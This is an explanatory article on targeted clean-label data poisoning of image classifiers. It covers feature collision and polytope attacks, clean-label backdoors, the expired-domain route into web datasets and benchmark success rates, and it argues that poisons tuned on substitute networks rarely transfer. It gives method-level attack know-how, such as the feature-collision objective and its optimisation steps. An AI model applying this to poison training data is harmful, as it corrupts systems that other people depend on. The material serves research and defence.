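# Why data poisoning attacks transfer poorly to unknown models

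## What does it mean to poison a model the attacker has never seen?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms. Real incidents since then include campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware.

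Image classifiers are exposed to poisoning because their developers collect training pictures from the web in bulk without inspecting them. Large public datasets are often lists of links, some of which point to expired domains. Anyone who buys those domains can choose the images that their links deliver to the next person who downloads the dataset. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

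An attacker who plants images like this rarely knows who will train on them or what network that person will use. So the attacker usually tunes the images on other networks and hopes they also work on the unknown one. In the best-studied family of attacks, which aim at a point in a network's internal representation of images, the tuned images mostly fail on the unknown network.

### A classifier in two parts

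A neural network processes an image in layers. All the layers before the last one form the feature extractor, written $\phi$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. This list is a point in the network's feature space. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 numbers per image. The last layer is a linear classifier. It computes a score for each class, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the classifier divides feature space along a flat boundary, with one class on each side.

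Suppose that an attacker has one particular photograph of a frog and wants a classifier to label it a ship. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) used this pair of classes in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. The frog photograph, called the target image, is not in the training set, and the attacker does not alter it. The classifier should still label every other image correctly, since a general fall in accuracy would reveal the attack.

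An attacker who could also write the labels could simply put the frog photograph into the training set several times, labelled "ship". According to NIST, this is so easy that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in which the attacker has no control over labels. The attacker must then use a clean-label poison, a slightly altered training example whose label still looks correct to a human. In the running example, this is a photograph of a ship with small changes to its pixels, which any reviewer would label "ship". Careful review offers little protection. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and intact labels, which is close to chance.

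This attack differs from a backdoor attack, in which poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch. A backdoor attacker therefore has to tamper with the test image as well as the training data.

Data poisoning is also related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at test time to fool a model that is already trained and stays fixed. A poisoner alters the training data instead of the test input, so the poison has to work through a training run that has not happened yet.

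Researchers score these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong output. A different wrong output counts as a failure. Success varies a good deal between target images, which an average doesn't show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on pictures of planes, with full knowledge of the victim's architecture and training scheme, and tested each attack in eight training runs. The average success rate was about 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every run and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

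### Feature collision

It is not obvious how a correctly labelled ship could make a network mistake a frog for a ship. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, gave a simple recipe, which they called feature collision. The attacker starts from an ordinary ship photograph $b$, the base image, and looks for a poison $p$ that solves

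$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|_2^2 \; + \; \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2 ,$$

where $t$ is the target image, the frog.

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the frog in feature space. Making it small means the network represents the two images almost identically. The second term is the squared distance in pixels between the poison and the original ship photograph. Keeping it small means the poison still looks like a ship to a human. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Both terms can be small at once because deep networks are so nonlinear that a slight change in pixels can move an image far in feature space.

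The search alternates between two steps. One is a gradient step that moves the image's features towards the frog's. The other replaces the image with a weighted average of itself and the base photograph, which pulls the pixels back towards the ship. The attacker repeats both steps until the features are close enough or a limit is reached, which was 1,000 repetitions in one experiment.

Many later versions drop the second term and put a hard limit on how far any pixel may move, because the soft penalty can distort an image too much. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) re-ran the original version and found that the penalty could leave a cat unrecognisable, so that its label no longer clearly fit the image. The paper's benchmark allows each pixel to change by at most 8 on the 255-step brightness scale. The attack can still work under a hard limit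 when the attacker knows the network, since Shafahi and colleagues reported undiminished success with a limit of 2.

### Why the collision works when the attacker knows the network

Suppose the victim uses the same extractor $\phi$ as the attacker, unchanged, and trains only the linear classifier on top. The poison is labelled "ship", but its features lie among those of the frogs, so a classifier trained on clean data alone would call it a frog. Training on the poison penalises that answer, so the boundary rotates until the poison is on the ship side. The target image is not in the training data, so training does not penalise classifying it as a ship, and it crosses the boundary too if its features are close enough to the poison's.

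How close is close enough follows from one line of algebra. Write the ship-versus-frog score as $s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + c$, positive for ship, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $c$ a constant. Then

$$s(t) = s(p) + w\cdot\big(\phi(t)-\phi(p)\big) \;\ge\; s(p) - \|w\|\,\|\phi(t)-\phi(p)\| .$$

So the frog is certain to score as a ship whenever

$$\|\phi(t)-\phi(p)\| \;<\; \frac{s(p)}{\|w\|} .$$

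The right-hand side is the poison's distance from the boundary, its margin. The left-hand side is the residual, which is the distance in a given network's feature space between the target image's features and the point where the attacker meant the poison to meet them. The residual has to be small compared with the margin, a condition Zhu and colleagues also state in words. They sketch a two-dimensional case in which the poisons are the closest training points to the target image but the best linear classifier still labels the target correctly, so being the nearest neighbour is not enough.

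The experiment that made the attack well known fits this account closely. Shafahi and colleagues froze InceptionV3's feature extractor and trained the last layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 pictures of each. They then added a single poison image and retrained the layer. They did this 1,099 times, with a different target image each time, and every attack succeeded. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other images, initially 99.5%, dropped by an average of 0.2%.

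The perfect score is partly due to the set-up, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training images. With more weights than images, and no duplicate images, a linear classifier can fit every training example exactly, so it was bound to classify the poison as labelled. A victim with more data per weight might misclassify a few training examples, possibly including the poison. Zhu and colleagues also make their experiments favourable to the attack by choosing training settings under which the victim overfits.

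### How the victim may train

The argument above leaned on a frozen extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a victim may train, and they differ in what happens to the poison's position in feature space:

1. In frozen-feature transfer learning, the victim keeps a pre-trained feature extractor fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top. The poison stays where the extractor puts it.
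2. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim starts from a pre-trained network and updates all its layers on the poisoned data. The features move during training, and the poison and the target image may drift apart.
3. In training from scratch, the victim starts from random weights and trains every layer on the poisoned data. The extractor that matters does not exist when the attacker makes the poison.

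Terminology varies across papers. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "fine-tuning" for the frozen-feature case, but elsewhere the term often refers to the second case.

Feature collision works best when the victim's feature extractor is frozen, and this setup remains common. Developers with little data routinely reuse an extractor that someone else trained on a large dataset. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to reward models, the networks that score outputs during the training of image generators. Most reward models of this kind rely on a frozen or partly frozen image encoder, such as the publicly available CLIP or BLIP.

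### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim network. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows its weights. For feature collision on a frozen extractor, this means the attacker knows $\phi$ and can compute the residual before releasing the poison. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture (the type and arrangement of the layers) but not the weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither.

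Shafahi and colleagues tested only the white-box setting. They defended this choice by arguing that many developers download the same few pre-trained networks, which an attacker can download too. This is a fair point about victims who use an off-the-shelf extractor without changing it, but it does not apply to those who train their own or who choose from the many now available without disclosing which.

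Some other work uses "black-box" more loosely. NIST's definition allows an attacker to query the model and read its answers, and much research on adversarial examples relies on that. A poisoner usually cannot do this, because the images have to be on the web before the victim collects them, and at that point there is no poisoned model to query. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has no access to the victim's outputs and can only collect training data similar to the victim's.

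### Substitute networks and transfer

Without the victim's extractor, the attacker cannot evaluate the first term of the feature-collision objective. The attacker therefore trains or downloads a substitute network, which many papers call a surrogate, to stand in for the victim. The attacker solves the optimisation problem with the substitute's $\phi$ in place of the victim's and releases the resulting poisons. A poison made on one network transfers if it still causes the intended error in another network trained on data that includes it.

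In the frog-and-ship experiments, Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 18 substitutes, three from each of six architectures, and used them to alter five pictures of ships. The victim started with an extractor pre-trained on 48,000 images and then trained on a separate set of 500, of which the five poisons made up 1%. They repeated this for 50 different frogs. They counted a test as grey-box if the victim's architecture was among the six, although the victim had its own random seed and therefore its own weights. In the black-box tests, the victims used two other architectures, ResNet18 and DenseNet121.

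A substitute can differ from the victim network in at least four respects:

- **Architecture.** The two networks may have different layers and even feature spaces with different numbers of dimensions, so that their distances are not directly comparable.
- **Random seed.** Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order. Two runs of the same program with different seeds end in different weights.
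- **Pre-training data.** In one set of tests Zhu and colleagues gave substitutes and victims training sets that shared half their images or none, though all of them still came from CIFAR-10.
- **Training recipe.** This covers the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), data augmentation such as random flips and crops, and other settings. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a change of optimiser or the addition of augmentation can make a network markedly harder to poison.

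Published black-box tests rarely vary all four together. In the CIFAR-10 transfer-learning benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker has a ResNet-18 and the victims are a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2, but all three networks learned their features from the same dataset by the same recipe. An unknown victim's network could well differ more from the attacker's. Even under the milder conditions of published tests, Xu and colleagues describe a severe drop in performance for attacks that rely on substitutes, and they kept to the white-box setting to measure the strongest threat. Attacks can fail to transfer because the outcome depends on the residual in the victim's feature space, as the inequality above shows, and the attacker has made the residual small only in the substitute's.

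## How often do poisons made on one network work on another?

In published measurements, clean-label poisons mostly transfer less reliably than Cinà and colleagues suggest when they write that attacks computed on a substitute transfer to the victim with high probability "under some mild conditions". The papers that introduced these attacks are a poor guide to how well they transfer, because each chose its own network, pixel limit and classes, and some ran as few as ten trials on CIFAR-10. The benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues published in 2021 ran five attacks through the same transfer-learning test, and later papers still cite it for the size of the drop in attack success.

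### Five attacks under one set of rules

For the CIFAR-10 half of the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and froze the feature extractors. The victim trains a linear classifier on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class. The attacker may poison 25 of these, all from one class, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The attacker makes the poisons on the ResNet-18. The white-box rate is measured on that same network, and the black-box rate is the average over the other two. Each figure comes from 100 trials with randomly drawn target and base images, and every attack gets the same draws.

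The benchmark's attacker has a fairly generous budget of 25 poisons, or 10% of a class. To see how much of a class one attacker might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class.

The other half uses TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The extractors were trained on the first 100, and the victim trains a linear classifier on the remaining 100. The attacker has a VGG16 and 250 poisons, about half the images in one class. The black-box victims are a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2.

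| Attack | What the attacker does | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Moves each poison's features onto the target image's | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | Surrounds the target image's features with those of the poisons | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Does the same, with the target image at the centre | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
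| Clean-label backdoor | Makes images hard to recognise, then adds a small patch as trigger | 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Moves poisons' features onto those of an image with the patch | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack when the attacker knows the network, but its success rate falls by about nine tenths on both datasets when the network is unknown. The success rates of feature collision and Convex Polytope fall by between two thirds and 96%. Those of the two backdoor attacks barely change on CIFAR-10, but they were already low on the known network. The clean-label backdoor does slightly better on the unknown networks, though with 100 trials that difference is noise.

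Some of these numbers are uncertain because they are reported inconsistently. The paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 rates for feature collision (16% white-box and 3.5% black-box) and Convex Polytope (24% and 4.5%), without explanation. On the project's website, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list black-box feature collision on TinyImageNet at 32%, not 2%. The 32% is probably a typo, since the appendix repeats the 2% with the error bar that the paper uses only for fewer than five successes. The Bullseye Polytope figures are the same everywhere, so they are the safest to rely on.

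### How many of the hits are accidents?

The benchmark has no control in which the victim trains only on clean data. Even without poison, a classifier will sometimes assign a target image to the class the attacker wanted, so a black-box rate of 7% includes an unknown number of misclassifications that would have happened anyway.

The clean accuracies in the appendix allow a rough estimate. With clean training data, the VGG11 classifies 74.95% of test images correctly and the MobileNetV2 79.53%, so on average they get 22.8% wrong. If the attacker's class is a random one of the nine wrong classes, the expected rate of accidental hits is

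$$\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{25.05\% + 20.47\%}{2} \approx 2.5\%.$$

Some errors, such as mistaking a cat for a dog, are much more common than others, but that doesn't affect this average if the benchmark draws its class pairs evenly.

Feature collision's 7% success rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the attack probably beats chance by a few points. If the appendix's figure of 3.5% is correct, it may not beat chance at all. Bullseye Polytope beats chance by about 6 points on networks the attacker has not seen, compared with about 83 points on the network the attacker has. Subtracting the chance rate therefore makes the loss from changing networks look larger.

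Each TinyImageNet image has 99 wrong classes, so even a victim model that misclassified every image would choose the attacker's intended class only about 1% of the time. Bullseye Polytope's 10.5% success rate must therefore come mostly from the attack. The 0.5% and 1% rates in the same column could occur without an attack.

Accidents can matter more than this when the target images are hard to classify. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,000 CIFAR-10 target images, half of which they picked because clean networks often get them wrong, and paired each with the nine possible wrong classes. They discarded 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs (12.6%) because a clean model already gave the attacker's answer. That percentage is higher than any black-box rate in the table above.

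### An unknown network or just a harder one?

An attack may do worse in the black-box test because the victim network is harder to poison, even for an attacker who knows it, and not because the attacker lacks that knowledge. To test how fragile the attacks are, Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran each one in roughly the set-up of its original paper and then changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the original set-up | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
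|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 69% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% | – |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% | 11% |
| Pixel limit of 8 | 7% | 80% | 59% |
| Extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 25% |
| Class pair from the original paper | 80% | 83% | – |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 that the attacker knows | 4% | 88% | 18% |
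| Victim is a network that the attacker does not know | 4% | 16% | 2% |

Feature collision is fragile in nearly every respect. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduces its success as much as tightening the pixel limit does. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for image networks) are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, a common alternative. This is true for Convex Polytope, although the main text gives its success rate with SGD as 19% rather than 12%. For feature collision, normalisation and augmentation seem to cause most of the drop, since with both in place the attack succeeds slightly more often with SGD than with Adam.

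The choice of classes matters less here than the paper suggests. It describes success as highly dependent on the class pair and criticises earlier work for testing only one, such as frog and ship. But the pairs used in earlier work were slightly harder to attack than random ones, with success rates 12 points lower for feature collision and 5 points lower for Convex Polytope. The size of the training set can matter more. With 1% of the images poisoned throughout, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26% as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

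The last two rows partly separate the effect of a harder network from the effect of an unknown one. For feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the unknown victim was a ResNet-18, and Schwarzschild and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 with full knowledge of it. Feature collision succeeded 4% of the time in both cases. Its fall from 92% to 4% is therefore no evidence of poor transfer, because this version of the attack failed on a ResNet-18 even when the attacker knew the network. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell by 67 points, 51 with the switch to a ResNet-18 and 16 when the attacker no longer knew the network. The same comparison isn't possible for Convex Polytope, because its unknown victim was a MobileNetV2 and there is no figure for a known MobileNetV2.

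The main benchmark leaves the same question open, since it includes no attack on a VGG11 or MobileNetV2 that the attacker knows. Still, the change of network is probably the main cause of the gap between its white-box and black-box results. The two sets of victims share their data, pixel limit, optimiser and augmentation, so none of these can explain the gap. Larger poison budgets also help mainly on the known network. With 100 poisons, feature collision succeeded 59% of the time in the white-box test and 5% in the black-box test. With 250 poisons, which is every image of the base class, it succeeded 93% and 17% of the time. The black-box victims can still be poisoned, since feature collision succeeded against them 69% of the time when the attacker made the 250 poisons on several networks at once.

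### When the substitute is a close copy

In an older study, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) found a much smaller drop in success for images. They varied the attacker's knowledge of the input features, the learning algorithm and the training instances, as well as which features the attacker could modify, which they call leverage. Their attack, StingRay, resembles feature collision. It starts with images that have the label the attacker wants and are already close to the target image in a hidden layer of the substitute network, then moves them closer.

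Suciu and colleagues measured perceived success, on the attacker's substitute, separately from actual success, on the victim. Actual success counts only attacks that the attacker would launch after seeing them work on the substitute. The researchers tested a CIFAR-10 image classifier and Drebin, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 attributes, such as the permissions an app requests. For both systems, "features" means the raw inputs (pixels or app attributes), not the vectors that a feature extractor outputs.

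| What the attacker lacks | Image classifier: perceived | Image classifier: actual | Malware detector: perceived | Malware detector: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Some input features | 87% | 63% | 79% | 3% |
| The exact algorithm | 83% | 65% | 42% | 33% |
| Part of the training set | 73% | 68% | 69% | 27% |

In the image experiments, the attack's actual success rate never fell below 62% under any limit on the attacker's knowledge. Even when the attacker had full knowledge, perceived and actual success differed by 8 points, which Suciu and colleagues attribute to randomness in the training software. They conclude that keeping the architecture secret offers little protection.

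That conclusion probably does not extend to the networks in the 2021 benchmark. The substitutes in the image experiments had the same basic design as the victim, with one hidden layer fewer or half as many neurons in the fully connected layers. The attack was also easier because the attacker always aimed for the class that their own network ranked second for the target image, and fed the poisons to a network that had already finished its normal training. Poisons made up between an eighth and the whole of each batch, depending on the setting. The results are evidence that poisons survive small differences between networks, at least when other conditions favour the attacker.

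The malware results are much less favourable to the attacker. The 3% in the table is for an attacker who knew a fifth of the attributes. An attacker who knew 60% of them perceived 77% success but achieved 12%. The attacker had no warning of this gap, and perceived success was higher than with full knowledge. Drebin has no learned feature extractor, so an attack can fail to transfer simply because the two models describe the same app by different attributes.

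Suciu and colleagues ran the same test on an adversarial-example attack against a handwritten-digit classifier, and the attack transferred worse than their poisons did. It worked 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. When the substitute had one layer fewer than the victim, 99% of the examples fooled the substitute but only 10% fooled the victim.

### Easy and hard target images

An average black-box success rate of 8% could mean that the attack has a small chance of working on every target image, or that it works nearly every time on a few images. The second seems more likely, because the white-box results of Xu and colleagues varied widely between target images. They also found a way to predict much of that variation without running an attack.

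Researchers trained 100 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data from different random seeds and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly over 40 passes through the data. In each class, they then attacked the 50 images classified correctly most often and the 50 classified correctly least often. They ran 72,000 attacks in all, using gradient matching, which is designed for victim networks trained from scratch. For pictures of planes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most reliably classified images and 94% of the time on the least reliably classified. For pictures of birds, average success ranged from 60% to 84% depending on which wrong class the attacker chose.

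The final network's confidence is a poor substitute for this score. Xu and colleagues chose two groups of plane pictures that the final network labelled correctly with over 99% average confidence. Attacks succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other. The groups differed in how steadily networks had classified the images during training.

The gap was even wider for Bullseye Polytope against a VGG-13. The attack never succeeded on the most reliably classified images but succeeded on about two thirds of the least reliably classified ones. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching did worst on the images with the lowest scores. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

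Xu and colleagues cite the 2021 benchmark for the severe black-box drop they mention, so their paper is not a second measurement of it. If black-box attacks follow the same pattern as these white-box ones, their few successes will come mainly from images that are already hard for networks to classify, and accidental hits come from those images too. A black-box test would have to compare poisoned and clean runs on the same target images to distinguish successful attacks from accidental hits.

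### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The benchmark's figures are five years old, and its networks date from 2014 to 2018. Few newer black-box tests measure the same thing. Some cover backdoors with a visible or hidden trigger, which can transfer well. For example, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports an attack that still works when the substitute's architecture and optimiser differ from the victim's.

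Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Infusion*. They alter training images to change the label a network gives one chosen test image. Their method uses influence functions rather than aiming at a point in feature space. These functions use a network's gradients to estimate how a small edit to a training example would shift the trained weights, and thus the probability of the wanted class. Rosser and colleagues select the 100 most influential of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, edit them to raise that probability, and repeat the last of ten passes through the training data with the edited images.

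On the network that the attacker used, the wanted class came out on top in 37% of 2,000 trials, up from 10% before poisoning. The starting rate was 10% because Rosser and colleagues tried all ten classes for each test image, including the correct one, and one of the ten was always the network's existing answer. Poisoning therefore raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points.

Rosser and colleagues tested transfer by making poisons on a small ResNet and on a simple convolutional network, then evaluating each set on both. They used three test images for each of 100 combinations of true and wanted class. When tested on the other network, the poisons often raised the probability of the wanted class by 0.2 to 0.5, whereas random noise raised it by at most 0.1. Poisons from the simple network generally worked better on the ResNet than poisons from the ResNet did on the simple network.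 Rosser and colleagues call the transfer weak.

These numbers cannot be compared directly with the 7% and 8.5% from the 2021 benchmark. They are changes in probability, and a rise of 0.3 may not change the label. The published charts also show the best result for each combination of classes, not the average. The poisons in the main experiments have to work through just one pass of training, while a real victim would usually train for longer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the method has reliable effects only on images, and that its effects on transformers and language models shrink as training continues.

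## Why do separately trained networks have different feature spaces?

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, and many different sets of features lead to the same outputs. Which set a network learns depends on its architecture and on chance, so even the networks in the 2021 benchmark, which shared their training data and recipe, have different feature spaces.

### The same outputs from different features

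A change to a network's features does not raise the training loss if the later layers undo it. The simplest such change is a reordering. If two hidden units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ orderings, so there is no reason to expect the twelfth feature of one network to match the twelfth feature of another. Features can also differ in scale. Most image networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect.

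The last feature layer has more freedom, because only a linear classifier comes after it. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this to construct two networks with the same function. Take a network with features $\phi(x)$ and classifier weights $w$, and any invertible matrix $Q$. Give a second network the features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$. Its score is

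$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x),$$

which equals the first network's score for every possible input.

An example with two features shows how much the feature space can change. Suppose the earlier layers compute two positive quantities $u$ and $v$ from an image, and the score is $u - v$, with a positive score meaning "ship". The three networks below all compute this score.

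| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | $(u,\; v)$ | $(u+v,\; v)$ | $(\max(u-v,0),\; \max(v-u,0))$ |
| Classifier weights | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -2)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| First frog (score −1) | (2, 3) | (5, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Second frog (score −1) | (3, 4) | (7, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Ship (score 3) | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Distance between the two frogs | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Distance from first frog to ship | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

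The first frog's nearest neighbour is the other frog in network A but the ship in network B. An invertible matrix converts A's features into B's, so the two networks hold the same information, but the matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, which changes the nearest neighbour. Network C keeps only the difference between $u$ and $v$, so the two frogs have identical features in C, and no matrix can recover A's features from C's.

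Some of these differences matter more to a poisoner than others. Reorderings and rotations preserve all distances, and no matrix can separate two images whose features are identical. A perfect feature collision would therefore survive every change from A to B, but not a change from C to A.

### What decides which features a network learns

The random starting weights determine what each unit learns to respond to. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that if the starting weights follow a normal distribution, rotating a layer's activations does not change the probability of any training trajectory. So if networks trained from two random seeds learn similar features, those features should be arbitrarily rotated relative to each other.

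Training does favour some stretched versions of a feature space over others, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds have similar leading principal components, the directions along which the images' features vary most. Distances between images depend mainly on those directions, so they are also similar across seeds. This is evidence that separate training runs do not end in wholly unrelated spaces.

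Symmetries explain only part of the variety. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) notes that a network with many more weights than it needs can reach the lowest training loss in exponentially many ways, even if reorderings count as the same solution. The paper describes two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each training run produces internals that are incompatible with every other run's. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all good networks end up with roughly the same internals.

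Differences in architecture make feature spaces differ further. A standard ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image and a standard MobileNetV2 produces 1,280, so no invertible matrix can map one space to the other. Zhu and colleagues note that feature vectors from different extractors also differ in magnitude, and they divide distances by the magnitude of the target image's vector before comparing networks. Architecture also affects which information the features keep. Many image networks average each feature over all positions in the image before the classifier, which discards where a pattern occurred, while a network without that step can keep its location.

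Architecture also affects how similar networks' representations are. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process sequences, on three tasks. Their representations clustered by architecture under two different similarity measures.

### Does a gap in accuracy prove a gap in features?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the feature spaces of different networks "should be very different" because the networks usually have different accuracies. They reason that a network separates its features with one linear classifier, which "has a unique solution" for given features, so networks with the same feature space would have the same accuracy.

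Two networks with different accuracies must have different features for at least one image. If their features were the same for every image, the best linear classifier on those features would also be the same, so the networks would make the same errors and have the same accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues state uniqueness without conditions, but it needs some. It holds if the training loss is convex in the weights, as the usual cross-entropy loss is for a linear classifier, and includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty makes the loss strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. Without the penalty, uniqueness can fail in two common ways:

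- If some linear classifier fits every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a larger number always lowers the loss further, so no best classifier exists.
- If there are more weights than training images, feature space has directions along which no training image varies. Weights in those directions leave the training loss unchanged but can change the label of a test image. The dog-and-fish experiment of 2018 is an example.

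The argument also depends on both classifiers being trained on the same images, with the same loss and penalty, until they reach the minimum. Real training usually stops before that point, so two networks with identical features could have different accuracies only because their last layers differ.

Even if all these conditions hold, they imply only that the features differ for at least one training or test image. Feature spaces can also differ between networks with equal accuracy, as they do for networks A, B and C, which have the same accuracy on any set of images. Two networks with equal accuracy can also compute different functions. If each classifies 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, each makes 500 errors, and the two networks could make them on entirely different images.

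Gupta and colleagues found different features in networks with equal accuracy. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, all to about 95% accuracy. They then searched for a perturbation to a hidden layer's activations that would make a network assign images to a chosen wrong class. These perturbations worked on the networks they were optimised against but mostly failed on the others, with occasional success in the first layer. Reordering the units would be enough to cause this, so the experiment is better evidence of different coordinates than of different distances.

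Accuracy also doesn't determine how far apart two networks' features are near a particular image. If one network classifies 94% of 10,000 images correctly and another 95%, they must differ on at least 100 images. But those images may lie so close to the decision boundary that a tiny shift in features changes their labels, and the attacker's target image need not be among them. Only measurements can therefore support the word "very" in Zhu and colleagues' conclusion.

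### Centred kernel alignment

Two feature spaces are awkward to compare directly when their units differ in order and number. Kornblith and colleagues instead compare relations between images. They run the same $n$ images through both networks and subtract each feature's mean. This gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and one column per feature. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of images' feature vectors in the first network, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second.

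Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, treats each table as one long vector. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two, and runs from 0 to 1. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

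where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Reordering the units, rotating the space or rescaling all features by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues made CKA sensitive to such stretching because, as they prove, a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two representations with as many independent features as there are images.

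CKA gives most weight to directions along which the images vary a lot, so it can miss differences that matter for individual images. For the three images above, networks A and C score 0.975, even though C merges two images that A keeps apart. Networks A and B score only 0.862, although a matrix converts one network's features into the other's. A real measurement needs far more than three images, but the formula works the same way.

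As a check, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and, for each layer in one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for earlier measures based on canonical correlation. This is good evidence that corresponding layers have something in common, but it doesn't show how close they are, because a layer only has to resemble its counterpart more than it resembles the other layers.

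Other results from the same paper bear more directly on feature collision, which aims at the last feature layer:

- As networks get wider, CKA between different seeds approaches 1, but it rises more slowly for later layers than for early ones.
- Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 have similar early layers but not similar later ones.
- In the 64-unit layer just before the classifier, two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds share a subspace of only about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes.

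The last of these is probably the most informative. The networks share the few directions that account for most of the variation between images. Differences in the remaining fifty or so directions barely lower the score, because natural images vary little along them.

Both low and high CKA scores can be misleading. Bansal and colleagues observe that adding 1,000 random, useless features to a representation lowers the score, even though the useful features are unchanged. They also report that CKA can be as low as 0 for networks that differ only in seed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test with a related measure in which two untrained random networks scored higher than a pair trained for the same task. This can happen because both networks receive the same images, and early layers can largely reproduce the similarities between those images.

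### Model stitching

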